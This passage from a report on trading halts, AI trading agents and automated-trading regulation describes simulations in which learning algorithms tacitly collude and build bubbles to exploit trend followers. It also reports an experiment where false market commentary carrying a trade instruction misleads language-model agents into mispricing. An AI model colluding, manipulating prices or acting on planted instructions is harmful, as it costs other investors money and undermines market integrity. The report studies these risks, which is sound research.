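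The United States had four market-wide trading halts in 2020, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. Each followed a 7% fall as the coronavirus spread. The only earlier halt, in October 1997, resembled the Chinese cases. The Dow reached its first limit that day at 2:36 p.m., and when trading resumed half an hour later, it fell to the second limit within 24 minutes. In 2020 the market never reached the second limit, which is now six percentage points below the first, although it closed down about 12% on 16 March.

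The wider gap may have helped, but those days are a poor test of it. Three of the halts came within about five minutes of the opening, which left little time to observe how traders behaved as the market approached the limit. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought the falls seemed to accelerate just before the halts. Chen told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the S&P 500 approached the limit, and that the market would probably have been fine without a halt. Both could be right, since prices can fall faster and faster while buyers and sellers are still able to trade.

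### 24 August 2015 and the pricing of funds

Halts in single shares can disrupt the pricing of everything that depends on them. On 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in Asia, the S&P 500 dropped more than 5% soon after the open. The drop was too small to trigger a market-wide halt, but SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, an average of nearly three each. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share.

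A market maker in such a fund works out the fund's price from the shares in the basket. If trading is paused in a fifth of the basket by value, and those shares could reopen up to 10% higher or lower, the fund's value is uncertain by 2% in either direction. A cautious market maker might then quote buying and selling prices 4% apart instead of a cent or two. With a gap that wide, a few impatient sellers can push the fund to the edge of its own price band and set off another pause.

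Moise (2023) studied more recent pauses and linked pauses in S&P 500 stocks to jumps in the largest fund that tracks the index. The pauses interfered with trading and split up the market when it was under stress. But they may have protected people from selling at absurd prices, as some did in May 2010.

### Comparing paused shares with similar ones

Guillaumie and colleagues collected 8,896 trading halts in shares and funds on 20 European venues between April and December 2016. The halts typically lasted about four minutes. For about half of them, they compared the ten minutes before the halt with the ten minutes after it. Volatility fell by an average of 1.7 basis points and spreads widened by 0.8 basis points. In the first two minutes after the halt, volatility had not clearly changed and spreads were 3.4 basis points wider. The best way to judge a halt is to compare it with a similar moment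 when trading continued, but the study had no such comparison.

Halts begin when volatility is unusually high, so volatility would probably have fallen without them. The study also left out the first 15 minutes of the day, when halts are most frequent, and most cases of several halts in a row. It looked at such series separately for 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the EU, when the venues halted trading 1,250 times. Spreads were 60 basis points narrower after a series of halts that day than before it, but the initial shock was also wearing off.

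The researchers estimated how much of the remaining uncertainty about a share's price disappeared during the auction that ended a halt, and for this they did have a comparison. In large companies' shares, about 30% of the uncertainty disappeared, compared with 12% in the regular midday auctions that some exchanges hold. This supports the argument that people use the time to work out a price.

*How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) studies the single-share pauses introduced in the United States after the 2010 flash crash. It matched pauses on Nasdaq with earlier episodes in which a share had moved about as much but trading had continued. Price discovery improved during the pauses, but afterwards prices were more volatile and trading was harder. The mere possibility of a pause also changed how traders behaved. The comparison is weakened by other changes between the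 two periods, including who was trading and how fast.

*Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) avoids that problem by using the Tokyo Stock Exchange's price limits, which are set in yen instead of percentages. A limit of ¥15 is 1.5% of a ¥1,000 share but 2.1% of a ¥700 share. If both would open 2% lower, the exchange pauses trading only in the first. Whether trading in a share pauses therefore depends partly on its price in yen, which has little to do with how volatile it is about to be.

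Kasahara and Yamada studied 77,528 pauses at the morning open in the shares of Japan's 500 largest companies from 2014 to early 2021. In a simple comparison, paused shares were more volatile afterwards than others. But using only the differences due to the yen limits, they estimated that a pause reduced volatility over the next half hour by about 31% and narrowed the spread by 7.6 basis points. Records of individual orders show that this was because traders sent new orders against the price move during a pause, and about 14% of the move had reversed by the time trading began.

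This study is the most convincing of the group, and its results support pauses. But the benefit was smaller when the whole market had moved sharply or a share had been falling, which is when a regulator would most want it. The pauses also came at the open, after price moves of a few percent. The exchange's parent company supplied the data and published the paper but did not write it.

The conflict with Hautsch and Horvath may come from the design of the pauses. US price bands are wide, so they mostly halt trading in small companies after large moves, and the pause lasts at least five minutes. Tokyo widens its limits every three minutes and opens a share as soon as buyers and sellers agree on a price within them. Toyota closed at ¥6,309 on 12 March 2020. At 9:00 a.m. the next day, orders implied an opening price of ¥5,850, and the share opened nine minutes later at ¥5,926.

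Only Winkelmann and Yao looked at official releases. They examined S&P 500 futures around US inflation reports from 2020 to 2025 and estimated how far each surprise should have moved the price. After most reports, the price settled close to the estimated level. When a report triggered a pause in futures trading, the price missed that level much more often, usually by moving too far in the direction of the news.

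They conclude that the pauses may distort prices. But a market that overreacts is more likely to hit a limit, so the overreaction could have caused the pause. The result still suggests that five seconds is too short to correct an overreaction.

### Halts timed to the news

A halt can also begin before news comes out, without a price move to trigger it. US-listed companies must warn their exchange before they publish important news during trading hours, and the exchange decides whether to halt trading in the share. Zechman (2017) found that exchanges are more likely to do so for bad news than for good. A halt is therefore a hint that the news is bad, and traders can act on it by trading competitors' shares before they know what the news is.

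Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002), in *Nasdaq Trading Halts*, compared two ways of reopening trading after a halt for company news. When trading resumed the same day after five minutes in which dealers posted prices without trading, spreads more than doubled and volatility rose to over nine times its normal level. When it resumed the next day after 90 minutes of such quoting, spreads were not significantly wider and volatility rose far less. Traders in the overnight halts also had a night to study the news, so the difference cannot be attributed to the longer quoting period alone.

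Grain traders have asked for similar halts around the crop reports of the US Department of Agriculture. The reports used to come out before the market opened, giving traders two hours to study them, according to Manitoba Co-operator's *CME pares back grain trading hours*. That ended when CME lengthened its trading day in May 2012. From June, CME also opened its trading floor about two hours earlier on report days so that floor traders could trade during the release (CME Group, 2012). In July the National Grain and Feed Association, which represents grain businesses, asked for a one-hour pause around each report, according to Farm Progress' *One-hour trade pause during crop report releases?* (2012). The association wanted more people to have equal access to the figures and time to prepare for large price moves.

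The idea of a pause came back during the US trade dispute with China, when Charles Jones, a finance professor at Columbia University, proposed a brief one modelled on trading halts for company news, according to Bloomberg's *Rise of Algos Spurs Call to Give Human Grain Traders a Break*. The debate now concerns round-the-clock trading, the subject of the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Futures markets that never sleep?* (2026). If grain futures never closed, the US Department of Agriculture could no longer publish outside trading hours, and a pause would be the only way to let people read a report before anyone trades on it.

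Pauses at fixed times would be much easier to evaluate than circuit breakers, because they would be scheduled in advance. An exchange could pause trading for a randomly chosen half of the year's reports, then compare spreads and price swings after those reports with those after the other half.

### How long readers need

The right length depends on who is supposed to finish reading. These are rough estimates, assuming that a person reads 240 words a minute:

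| Reader and document | Time needed | Shortest pause that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program, one number | Milliseconds | 5 seconds |
| Language model, short statement | 1 to 2 seconds | 5 seconds |
| AI agent that looks up companies and checks sources | Several minutes | 15 minutes |
| Person, 400-word statement | About 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Person, 40-page report | About an hour | One to two hours |

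When a pause starts matters as much as how long it lasts. In the earlier example, a trading firm's agent and a slightly slower market maker both read a court ruling in under two seconds. If the exchange stops trading just before the ruling comes out and reopens five seconds later with an auction, the market maker has time to cancel its stale quote. A circuit breaker would start only after the agent and others had moved the price, so the market maker would already have lost money. The circuit breaker could still protect slower investors from selling in the confusion that followed.

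A five-second pause would therefore remove most of the advantage of a faster language model, as long as the exchange knew when the release was coming, but it would do almost nothing for human traders. An hour-long pause would help both slower models and people, but it would expose traders to much larger changes in the asset's value, which they couldn't hedge in the paused market. If the value changes randomly, the typical change over an hour is about 27 times the typical change over five seconds.

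An auction at the end of the pause could start a new race, in which traders wait until the last instant to see everyone else's orders. Many European exchanges prevent this by ending the auction at a random moment.

None of this works for a president's post that arrives without warning. The White House could notify exchanges a few minutes ahead, as companies do, but more people would then know that news was coming, and some might trade on the warning. An exchange could also halt trading as soon as a post appeared, but its software would need about a second to judge whether the post mattered, and faster programs would already have traded by then.

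### Related markets that stay open

When a market pauses, traders may turn to another one. Cui and Gozluklu (2016), in *Intraday rallies and crashes*, found that when a pause stopped trading in one US share, volume and volatility rose in related shares that were still trading. A pause for a crop report could have the same effect on the shares of fertiliser makers or on grain futures abroad.

Guillaumie and colleagues found that when a share's main exchange halted trading, activity fell sharply on other exchanges that were still open, because traders there were waiting for the main exchange to set a price. They call this a hidden circuit breaker. Something similar may have happened to sterling in October 2016, when futures trading paused.

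Stopping related markets together would prevent both problems. In a US market-wide halt, exchanges stop trading shares together, and index futures stop too. In a 2016 survey cited by Guillaumie and colleagues, only six of 15 exchange operators that ran both share and derivatives markets coordinated halts between the two. Coordination is harder still for an inflation report, because it also moves government bonds and currencies, and much of that trading takes place directly between dealers, where no single exchange can halt it.

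## Experiments with human traders, learning algorithms and language models

Market records rarely show which trades came from AI agents, and exchanges seldom test new rules under controlled conditions. In a laboratory or simulated market, researchers set the asset's true value, choose the trading rules and record every decision. But these markets are much simpler than real ones, and the traders are usually students or programs that have only the information the researchers give them.

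### People in continuous markets and auctions

The sniping model of Budish and colleagues predicts that batch auctions will reduce sniping, spending on speed and the bid-ask spread. Aldrich and López Vargas (2019), in *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, tested these predictions with 144 people at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Groups of six traded one asset for eight four-minute periods. Participants could act as market makers and set a spread, act as snipers, or stay out, and they could switch at any moment. A program carried out each person's chosen strategy, so human reaction times did not matter.

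The programs took half a second to react when the asset's value changed. For a running fee, a participant could cut this to a tenth of a second. Half of the markets used a continuous order book and the other half held an auction every three seconds. In the calm markets, the value jumped about once every four seconds, and in the volatile ones about once a second. In each cell below, the first figure is for continuous trading and the second for auctions:

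| Measure | Calm | Volatile, few investors | Volatile, many investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants acting as market makers | 54%, 78% | 30%, 79% | 40%, 73% |
| Participants acting as snipers | 31%, 21% | 58%, 15% | 50%, 14% |
| Participants paying for speed | 56%, 20% | 69%, 32% | 69%, 21% |
| Narrowest spread on offer | 0.23, 0.10 | 0.68, 0.18 | 0.71, 0.15 |
| Typical gap between price and true value | 0.35, 0.21 | 0.51, 0.41 | 0.46, 0.38 |

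Auctions did better on every measure, and the difference in sniping was largest in the volatile markets. The spread was three to nine times as variable under continuous trading. Aldrich and López Vargas also report much steadier prices in the auctions, but this evidence is less reliable than the evidence on spreads because the price figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of their data. In one continuous market, prices reportedly typically changed by more than six units from one trade to the next, yet stayed within about half a unit of a value that moved by about half a unit at a time.

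The theory predicts that everyone buys speed in a continuous market and nobody does in an auction. Behaviour moved in that direction but did not fully match the prediction. The auctions could not reach the predicted spread of zero because the software did not allow spreads below 0.10.

The test was unfavourable to auctions in one respect, because a fast sniper had a lead of 0.4 seconds in every three-second interval, or 13% of the time. In the example of a tenth-of-a-second auction and a 100-microsecond lead, the share is 0.1%. A programming error also favoured the earlier of two orders at the same price, which gave people in the auctions an extra reason to buy speed.

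A more serious limitation is that everyone saw each new value at once and could immediately close a trade at that value. The experiment shows that people respond to the incentives in the sniping model, but not how much of real trading those incentives explain or what happens when traders disagree about what the news means.

### Spending on speed behind a speed bump

Trading firms keep their spending on speed secret, so it is hard to tell from market data whether a speed bump reduces it. Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, had 56 University of Toronto students race for stale quotes, mostly in groups of three. Each quote was worth 100 coins to the student whose order arrived first and nothing to the others. A computer market maker cancelled the quote after five seconds on average. Before each race, students received 10 or 20 coins, which they could keep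 or spend on speed.

With one of the three technologies in the experiment, students who spent all their coins cut their average delay from 5 seconds to 1.25. Suppose each of three students has 10 coins. If nobody buys speed, each wins 25% of the races and expects to end up with 35 coins. If all three spend everything, each wins about 31% and expects to end up with 31 coins. All three are worse off than if nobody had bought speed, but a student who alone bought no speed would win only 10% of the races and expect to end up with 20 coins.

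Khapko and Zoican then added delays of one, three or five seconds on average:

| Delay | Share of coins spent on speed |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Fixed, for everyone | 75% |
| Random, for everyone | 71% |
| Fixed, for the students but not the market maker | 60% |
| Random, for the students but not the market maker | 59% |

A fixed delay for everyone made no difference, because it does not change who arrives first. A random delay can change the order, since some students wait longer than others. Theory predicted this would increase spending, but it had no significant effect. Delaying only the students helped because it gave the market maker more time to cancel. With a fixed five-second delay, the quote is still available only 37% of the time. In the example, this reduces the value of full speed to a student whose rivals both have it from 21 extra coins to about 8, which is less than its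 cost of 10.

Even so, students spent about three-fifths of their coins, since they were also racing one another. The result supports the view that a delay like Alpha's weakens the speed race without ending it. The test has little bearing on IEX, whose delay works because the exchange reprices orders during it. It also did not test the main objection to taker-only delays, which is that a market maker can see a large investor buying elsewhere and withdraw its offer. The computer market maker in the test could not do this.

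### How learning algorithms come to compete less

In both experiments, people chose the strategy, but a program can also find one by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several such programs know an asset's value in each period and trade on it. The other participants are a market maker, noise traders who buy and sell at random, and investors who ignore the news and buy more when the price is low.

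The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every action in every situation it can distinguish. After a trade, it updates the entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (latest profit + discounted value of the best next action)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newest experience. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, less often as time passes.

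These programs learned to trade less aggressively than competition would lead them to, and all of them earned more as a result. In an invented example, two speculators know that a share is worth 12 cents more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by a cent. If each does the best it can given what the other does, each buys 4,000 shares. The price rises by eight cents, and each makes four cents a share, or $160. If each bought only 3,000, the price would rise by six cents, and each would make six cents a share, or $180. The price would then reflect half of the news instead of two-thirds.

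Restraint is hard to sustain, since a speculator that bought 4,500 shares while the other bought 3,000 would make $202.50. But suppose both respond to an unusually large price rise by buying 4,000 shares in each of the next two periods, which Dou and colleagues call a price-trigger strategy. Compared with what it would earn if both kept buying 3,000, the speculator that bought too much earns $22.50 more once and then $20 less twice. An algorithm that goes through this often enough lowers its estimate of the profit from aggressive trading. The algorithms exchange no messages, because each can infer from the price whether the others have held back.

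This works only when there is little random trading, because otherwise a large price rise may have nothing to do with the other speculators. The algorithms still became cautious in noisy markets, but for a different reason.

Suppose that a cautious strategy always earns $80, while an aggressive one earns $300 half the time and loses $100 half the time, for an average of $100. Ignoring future periods, an algorithm with an α of 0.2 that starts with the correct estimate for the aggressive strategy lowers it from $100 to $60 after one loss. It then switches to the cautious strategy and may never correct the estimate. A win raises the estimate to $140, but the algorithm keeps using the aggressive strategy, and two losses in a row then lower the estimate to about $54. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect. If all speculators learn to be too cautious in this way, they all make more money.

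In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein calls the price-trigger strategy "artificial intelligence" and the learning error "artificial stupidity". Profits were above the competitive level when random trading was light or heavy, but not when it was moderate. With light or heavy random trading, the market also became less liquid and prices less informative.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial author Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word collusion, asking "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" The objection is fair for the noisy markets, where each algorithm has learned something false. It is weaker for price-trigger strategies, which work because aggressive trading leads to a costly response. Other investors get the same worse prices whether or not the behaviour is called collusion.

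Real trading programs are less certain to behave this way. All the simulated speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues argue that this similarity helps but is not strictly necessary, and they describe the study as a proof of concept. Goldstein goes further and argues that the results should carry over to real markets because an algorithm has no awareness of being in a laboratory. That answers the worry that participants behave differently when watched, but a real market has changing rivals and rules, so the same algorithm may still learn something else there.

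Official releases also give an algorithm few chances to learn. The US publishes its inflation figure twelve times a year, and a court ruling may have no close precedent. A firm would have to train its program on simulated or historical releases, or on ordinary trading between releases. Tacit restraint is therefore more plausible among programs that trade with each other thousands of times a day than among agents that react to rare releases.

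### Planning ahead and exploiting trend followers

Basic Q-learning reacts to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) simulates algorithms with an added planning module that predicts how today's trades will change tomorrow's opportunities. The simulated market also contains trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means.

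The planning algorithms learned to create bubbles and profit from them. For example, if good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110, the algorithms buy heavily and push the price above $110. Trend followers respond to the rise by buying too, perhaps taking the price to $120, and the algorithms sell to them. The price then falls back to $110, which Goldstein (2026) describes as a crash-like reversal. After bad news, the algorithms can do the same in the other direction.

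Two problems make such a scheme hard to sustain. Once the price is far above the share's value, each algorithm gains by selling before the others. And if no large bubble forms, the others cannot easily punish an algorithm that broke the pattern. The algorithms nevertheless learned price-trigger rules that overcame both problems when trend following was strong, again without communicating.

A surprising inflation figure could provide a starting point for this strategy because it gives every informed trader a reason to buy or sell at the same moment. But the strategy needs a steady supply of trend followers who lose money. Real trend followers might change their rules or run out of funds, and better-funded arbitrageurs could sell into the bubble early. The simulations show that planning algorithms can find the strategy in a market where it is profitable, but they don't show that real markets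 often meet those conditions.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

Language models already have knowledge from their training text, so they don't need thousands of trades to form a strategy. Researchers have tested whether they herd, which in the broad sense means taking the same side of the market because they copy one another or respond alike to the same signal. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) covers only copying.

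Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. The asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Traders act one at a time, in random order, and can see all earlier trades. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with 32 simulated participants, ran the experiment separately with two Claude models, a Llama model and Amazon's Nova Pro, and averaged the results.

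In the version of the experiment where traders should always follow their private signal, the language models fully did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In a version where copying others can make sense, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models took the same side whatever their signal in at most 9% of decisions, compared with around 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they traded against the crowd.

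Following one's own signal, which Hansen and Lee call rational, is not always the most profitable choice. In the second version, the market maker believes that there is probably no news and barely changes the price. After two purchases, the price is about 58. A trader who knows that there is news can infer that the buyers probably had good signals, so even with a bad signal, that trader should value the asset at about 69 and buy. In most of their explanations, the language models left out the earlier trades and valued the asset at 30 on the bad signal alone. They never copied earlier trades, although doing so would have been the better choice in over a third of their decisions.

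The models behaved differently after Hansen and Lee told them when copying was optimal. They copied in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance, so the original result is only weak evidence that commercial agents would ignore the crowd.

Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the signals. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the results were much the same as before. When they reversed the colours and explained the new meaning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. This result matters for economic releases because the usual meaning of a number can reverse. Strong job growth is normally good news for companies, but it can lower share prices when investors expect the central bank to respond by raising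 interest rates.

### Pricing an asset and learning from other traders

Henning and colleagues (2025), whose work Hansen and Lee summarise, found that language models tended to price a risky asset near its fundamental value. The researchers gave the models the expected dividends and the interest rate, so the models could calculate that value. The experiment therefore tested whether an agent would use a known value, which is more like trading on an inflation figure than interpreting a court ruling.

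An agent that does not fully understand a ruling may still learn from others' trades. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested this in 1,772 small prediction markets, where a contract pays 1 or 0 depending on the answer to a yes-or-no question. Three language-model agents each held part of the information, and together they had enough to know the answer. They could infer one another's information from prices.

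In the two easiest kinds of market, the median price implied a probability near 1 for the correct answer. The median probability was 0.73 in a harder kind and 0.5, no better than chance, in the hardest. The hardest kind required several steps of reasoning about what traders knew about each other's knowledge. People in similar experiments rarely manage more than two such steps.

Galanis repeated the test in April 2026 with three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did better than the earlier models in the three easier kinds of market. In the hardest kind they did not find the answer more often, but prices stayed near 0.5 instead of moving far toward the wrong answer. This is better for anyone who relies on the price, because a price near 0.5 at least indicates doubt.

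The agents were also poor at planning. They revealed more of their private information in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in markets that lasted nine rounds, as if they expected each market to end early. Telling them to think strategically about later rounds made no difference. We can therefore infer little about these language models from the bubble-building algorithms in the Wharton simulations, because building a bubble requires planning ability that the models lacked. Newer models or agents with separate planning software may have it.

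### When investors decide whether to leave a fund

When many investors leave a mutual fund at once, the fund may need to sell assets at a loss to repay them, which leaves less for those who stay. An investor's best decision can therefore depend mainly on what the others will do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026; working paper 2025) compared Q-learning algorithms and language models in a simulation of this problem in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*.

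If the fund's assets are weak enough, it fails whatever investors do. If they are strong enough, it survives even if everyone leaves. In between, there are two reasonable outcomes: everyone stays because they expect the others to stay, or everyone leaves because they expect the others to leave.

All the Q-learning investors left the fund, even when it was strong. Those who left received a small but certain payment, while those who stayed sometimes got nothing because the fund defaulted. Each default lowered the algorithm's estimate of the value of staying. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. The same kind of error made the speculators in noisy markets too cautious, which raised their profits, but it left all the fund's investors worse off.

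The language models never left a strong fund. But in the range with two reasonable outcomes, identical models with identical instructions reached different conclusions about what the others would do. Some stayed and some left, so it was hard to predict how many would leave. When the researchers gave each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund's assets, the models' expectations became more alike and they took the same action. The Q-learning investors did not respond to this information.

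The two kinds of program faced the same fund and had the same goal, but their results were very different. So a firm cannot assume that AI traders will all panic or all stay calm.

### Capable models respond more alike

In the fund experiment, copies of the same model disagreed. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that different models traded more similarly the more capable they were.

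Ross and colleagues split each trade into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, and the remainder covers everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend. If the remainders are unrelated, they mostly cancel out in a large market. If they are correlated, some of their effect persists however many agents there are. The variance of the average remainder is

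(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

where N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's remainder and ρ is the average correlation between agents. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, which gives these results:

| Number of agents | Variance if unrelated | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
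| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the price gap, recent price moves, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers from each model per scenario, removed the part that the price gap explained and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The remainders were more similar in pairs that scored higher on general tests of ability. Having the same developer did not significantly affect the similarity, so a market with agents from several suppliers may be less diverse than the number of suppliers suggests.

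There is less statistical evidence than 21 pairs suggests, because each model appears in six of them. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower the measured correlation even if they responded alike on average. Collecting five answers per scenario reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The remainder is also not necessarily an error, since two good traders may both be right to pay attention to an analyst. Greater ability could reduce the size of the remainder, σ², while raising the correlation. Ross and colleagues show that the correlation rises, but not that its product with σ² does.

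### Accurate and false information in the same market

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a simulated market with noise traders and a market maker. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after another third. Every agent received a slightly inaccurate estimate of this value. Each run used copies of only one model, and their share of the market varied between runs from none to all.

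The price stayed closer to the true value when the market had more language models. When they made up the whole market, the gap depended on how strongly each model traded on mispricing. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite traded most strongly and left an average gap of 1.3, compared with 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious. The agents' similar behaviour helped here because they agreed on something true.

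In the next test, the agents also read eight pieces of market commentary in every round. In one version, the commentary was generic and pointed in different directions, and the price still followed the true value. In the other, the agents read in all eight pieces that the displayed estimate was 25% to 30% too high and that they should trade on a lower one. With the full share of language models, the average pricing error in this second version was five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders.

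For example, when the asset's value jumps to 120 and the price is still near 100, the agents should buy, but an agent that believes the false commentary thinks the asset is worth between 84 and 96, so it sells. Every order moved the price in the right direction with the generic commentary, but with the false commentary only 68% of the Gemini model's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst, which fits the argument that ability does not protect a market from shared false information, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

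Volatility also rose with the share of language models, even when the commentary was generic. Prices can therefore be more accurate on average but also more volatile, which matters to a market maker who has to post quotes throughout.

The false commentary was an extreme test because it reached every agent in every round, never changed its message and contained an instruction to trade. The agents had no other source to check and faced no informed human traders. After the false White House report in 2013, by contrast, corrections appeared within minutes. The experiment is good evidence that agents can fail together, but not of how large the resulting error would be in a real market.

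### Why the results seem to conflict

Hansen and Lee's models rarely followed the crowd, while Ross and colleagues' models made similar trades. The same agents can do both, because traders can make similar trades without copying anyone.

In the earlier example of ten agents, a false story almost never fooled most of them at once when their mistakes were unrelated, but it could fool all ten when they shared a model and sources. Ignoring the crowd therefore protects a market when each agent has its own signal, as in Hansen and Lee's experiment, but does nothing when they all have the same one. An official release is a shared signal, since all the agents read the same document.

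Anand and colleagues' language models disagreed for a different reason. They had to guess what other investors would do, and nothing in their instructions favoured one guess. The agents in Ross and colleagues' simulated market could act on an estimate of the asset's value. Even in the fund experiment, the language models behaved more alike once they had some information about the fund. A clear inflation figure should therefore produce more uniform trading than a vague statement about a bank's health, where each agent also has to judge whether others will panic.

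Studies of learning algorithms show that Q-learning traders can also end up on the same side of the market because they have had similar profits and losses, even when they share no text. Giving them varied news sources would do little to prevent this, just as private information did not change the behaviour of the Q-learning investors in the fund experiment.

### How far the experiments reach

Each of these studies used three to eleven language models, and newer models have since replaced many of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the colour error but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not, so a specific mistake in an old model is poor evidence about current ones. A tendency that persists or grows with ability, such as the similarity that Ross and colleagues measured, deserves more attention.

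Some small changes in instructions also had large effects. Agents that had never copied often did so once their instructions included an explanation of when to copy. But telling agents to act like a professional trader or a fearful human hardly changed Hansen and Lee's results. It is hard to predict which instructions will matter, and trading firms don't publish theirs. Some of the original experiments are also well known, so a model may reproduce the textbook answer from its training text.

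The experimental markets lack most of what makes a release dangerous. They have one asset, no borrowed money and no stop-loss orders. Ross and colleagues' market maker always keeps its spread at 0.5%, while real market makers withdraw before scheduled news and during sharp falls. The simulation therefore can't reproduce how buyers disappeared in the flash crashes, which made those crashes so severe.

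Hardly any of the tests with AI agents involve latency. The agents trade in rounds or take turns, and Galanis chose a market that fills every order immediately so that delays would not affect the results. Speed mattered in the two laboratory studies with people, but the participants had nothing to interpret. None of these experiments combined a document, an order book and agents that read at different speeds.

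Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give several language models an invented court ruling, submit each model's order as soon as it finishes reading, and compare continuous trading with auctions held every few seconds. They could also vary how many agents use the same model and whether the ruling is genuine within the experiment or a forgery. This would show directly whether a longer auction lets slower readers catch up and whether it also gives a shared mistake more time to spread.

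Galanis notes that Robinhood, a large US retail broker, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. If many customers choose one of a few popular models and ask it to trade on the day's news, their orders may resemble those in Ross and colleagues' single-model markets more than the orders of professional firms do, because those firms have their own data and instructions.

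### Project Logos

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) announced a joint project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will place language-model agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026).

The researchers aim to observe how the agents interpret information, divide money among assets and respond to limits on what they can do, and to find out which conditions make the agents' decisions more or less alike. According to a BIS project poster, they will also examine whether agents amplify price moves under stress and explore ways to change the agents' behaviour. They plan to produce a working prototype and a report.

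BIS listed the project as ongoing on 4 June and gave no results. The comparison with fixed-rule managers would fill a gap, because Ross and colleagues compared language models only with traders who buy and sell at random, which is a low standard. Testing ways to change the agents' behaviour could also show whether different instructions or data make them less alike. But the published plan concerns how managers divide their money, not the order in which their trades arrive. The project is therefore more likely to show whether agents buy the same assets after a release than which of them reaches a stale quote first.

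## What regulators require and propose for AI trading agents

The main US and EU rules on automated trading already apply to AI agents, although they do not mention them. The US rule covers every order that a broker sends to a stock exchange, and the EU rules cover any program that decides on orders with little or no human involvement. In 2026 officials began asking whether such rules would be enough if many agents traded at once.

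### Order checks in the United States

The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010. Until then, some brokers let customers' programs send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any check. The rule requires automatic checks before an order reaches the exchange. These must block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, look like duplicates, or have an implausible price or size. The broker must control the checks itself, even if a customer's program generated the order, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

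The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, then one of the largest US market makers. In the summer of 2012, Knight installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers but not the eighth. On 1 August, an old program on that server began sending orders without tracking whether they had already been filled. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. The account involved had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the other seven servers. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

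An AI agent could cause similar losses, and the same checks would limit them. The checks depend only on the order, so they still work after an agent rewrites its strategy.

The CFTC regulates futures, which are traded heavily when inflation figures come out. In 2015 it proposed detailed rules for automated traders, including one that would have given it access to their source code without a subpoena. Trading firms objected, and in 2020 the commission dropped the proposal and adopted three broad principles, which leave most of the details to the exchanges.

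Such limits apply to one trader or broker at a time. If 50 firms' agents misread a court ruling and each sells 2,000 futures contracts, every firm may be well within its limit, but together they sell 100,000, a third more than the fund company's program sold in May 2010.

Another US rule is a poor fit for agents that modify their own strategies. FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, requires people at a broker to pass an exam and register if they are mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm. When an agent makes the modification itself, it is unclear who must register.

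### Testing and kill functions in the European Union

The EU regulates how firms develop and run trading algorithms, as well as the orders those algorithms send. The rules come from MiFID II, which has applied since January 2018, and its technical standards. The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

| Stage | What the trading firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before use | Test the algorithm away from live markets and have a designated person approve it |
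| At launch | Limit the algorithm's orders, positions and trading venues |
| During trading | Block orders outside price and size limits, and monitor trading with alerts within five seconds |
| In an emergency | Immediately cancel any or all unfilled orders at every venue |
| Every year | Review the algorithms and controls, and test the systems at twice their recent peak load |

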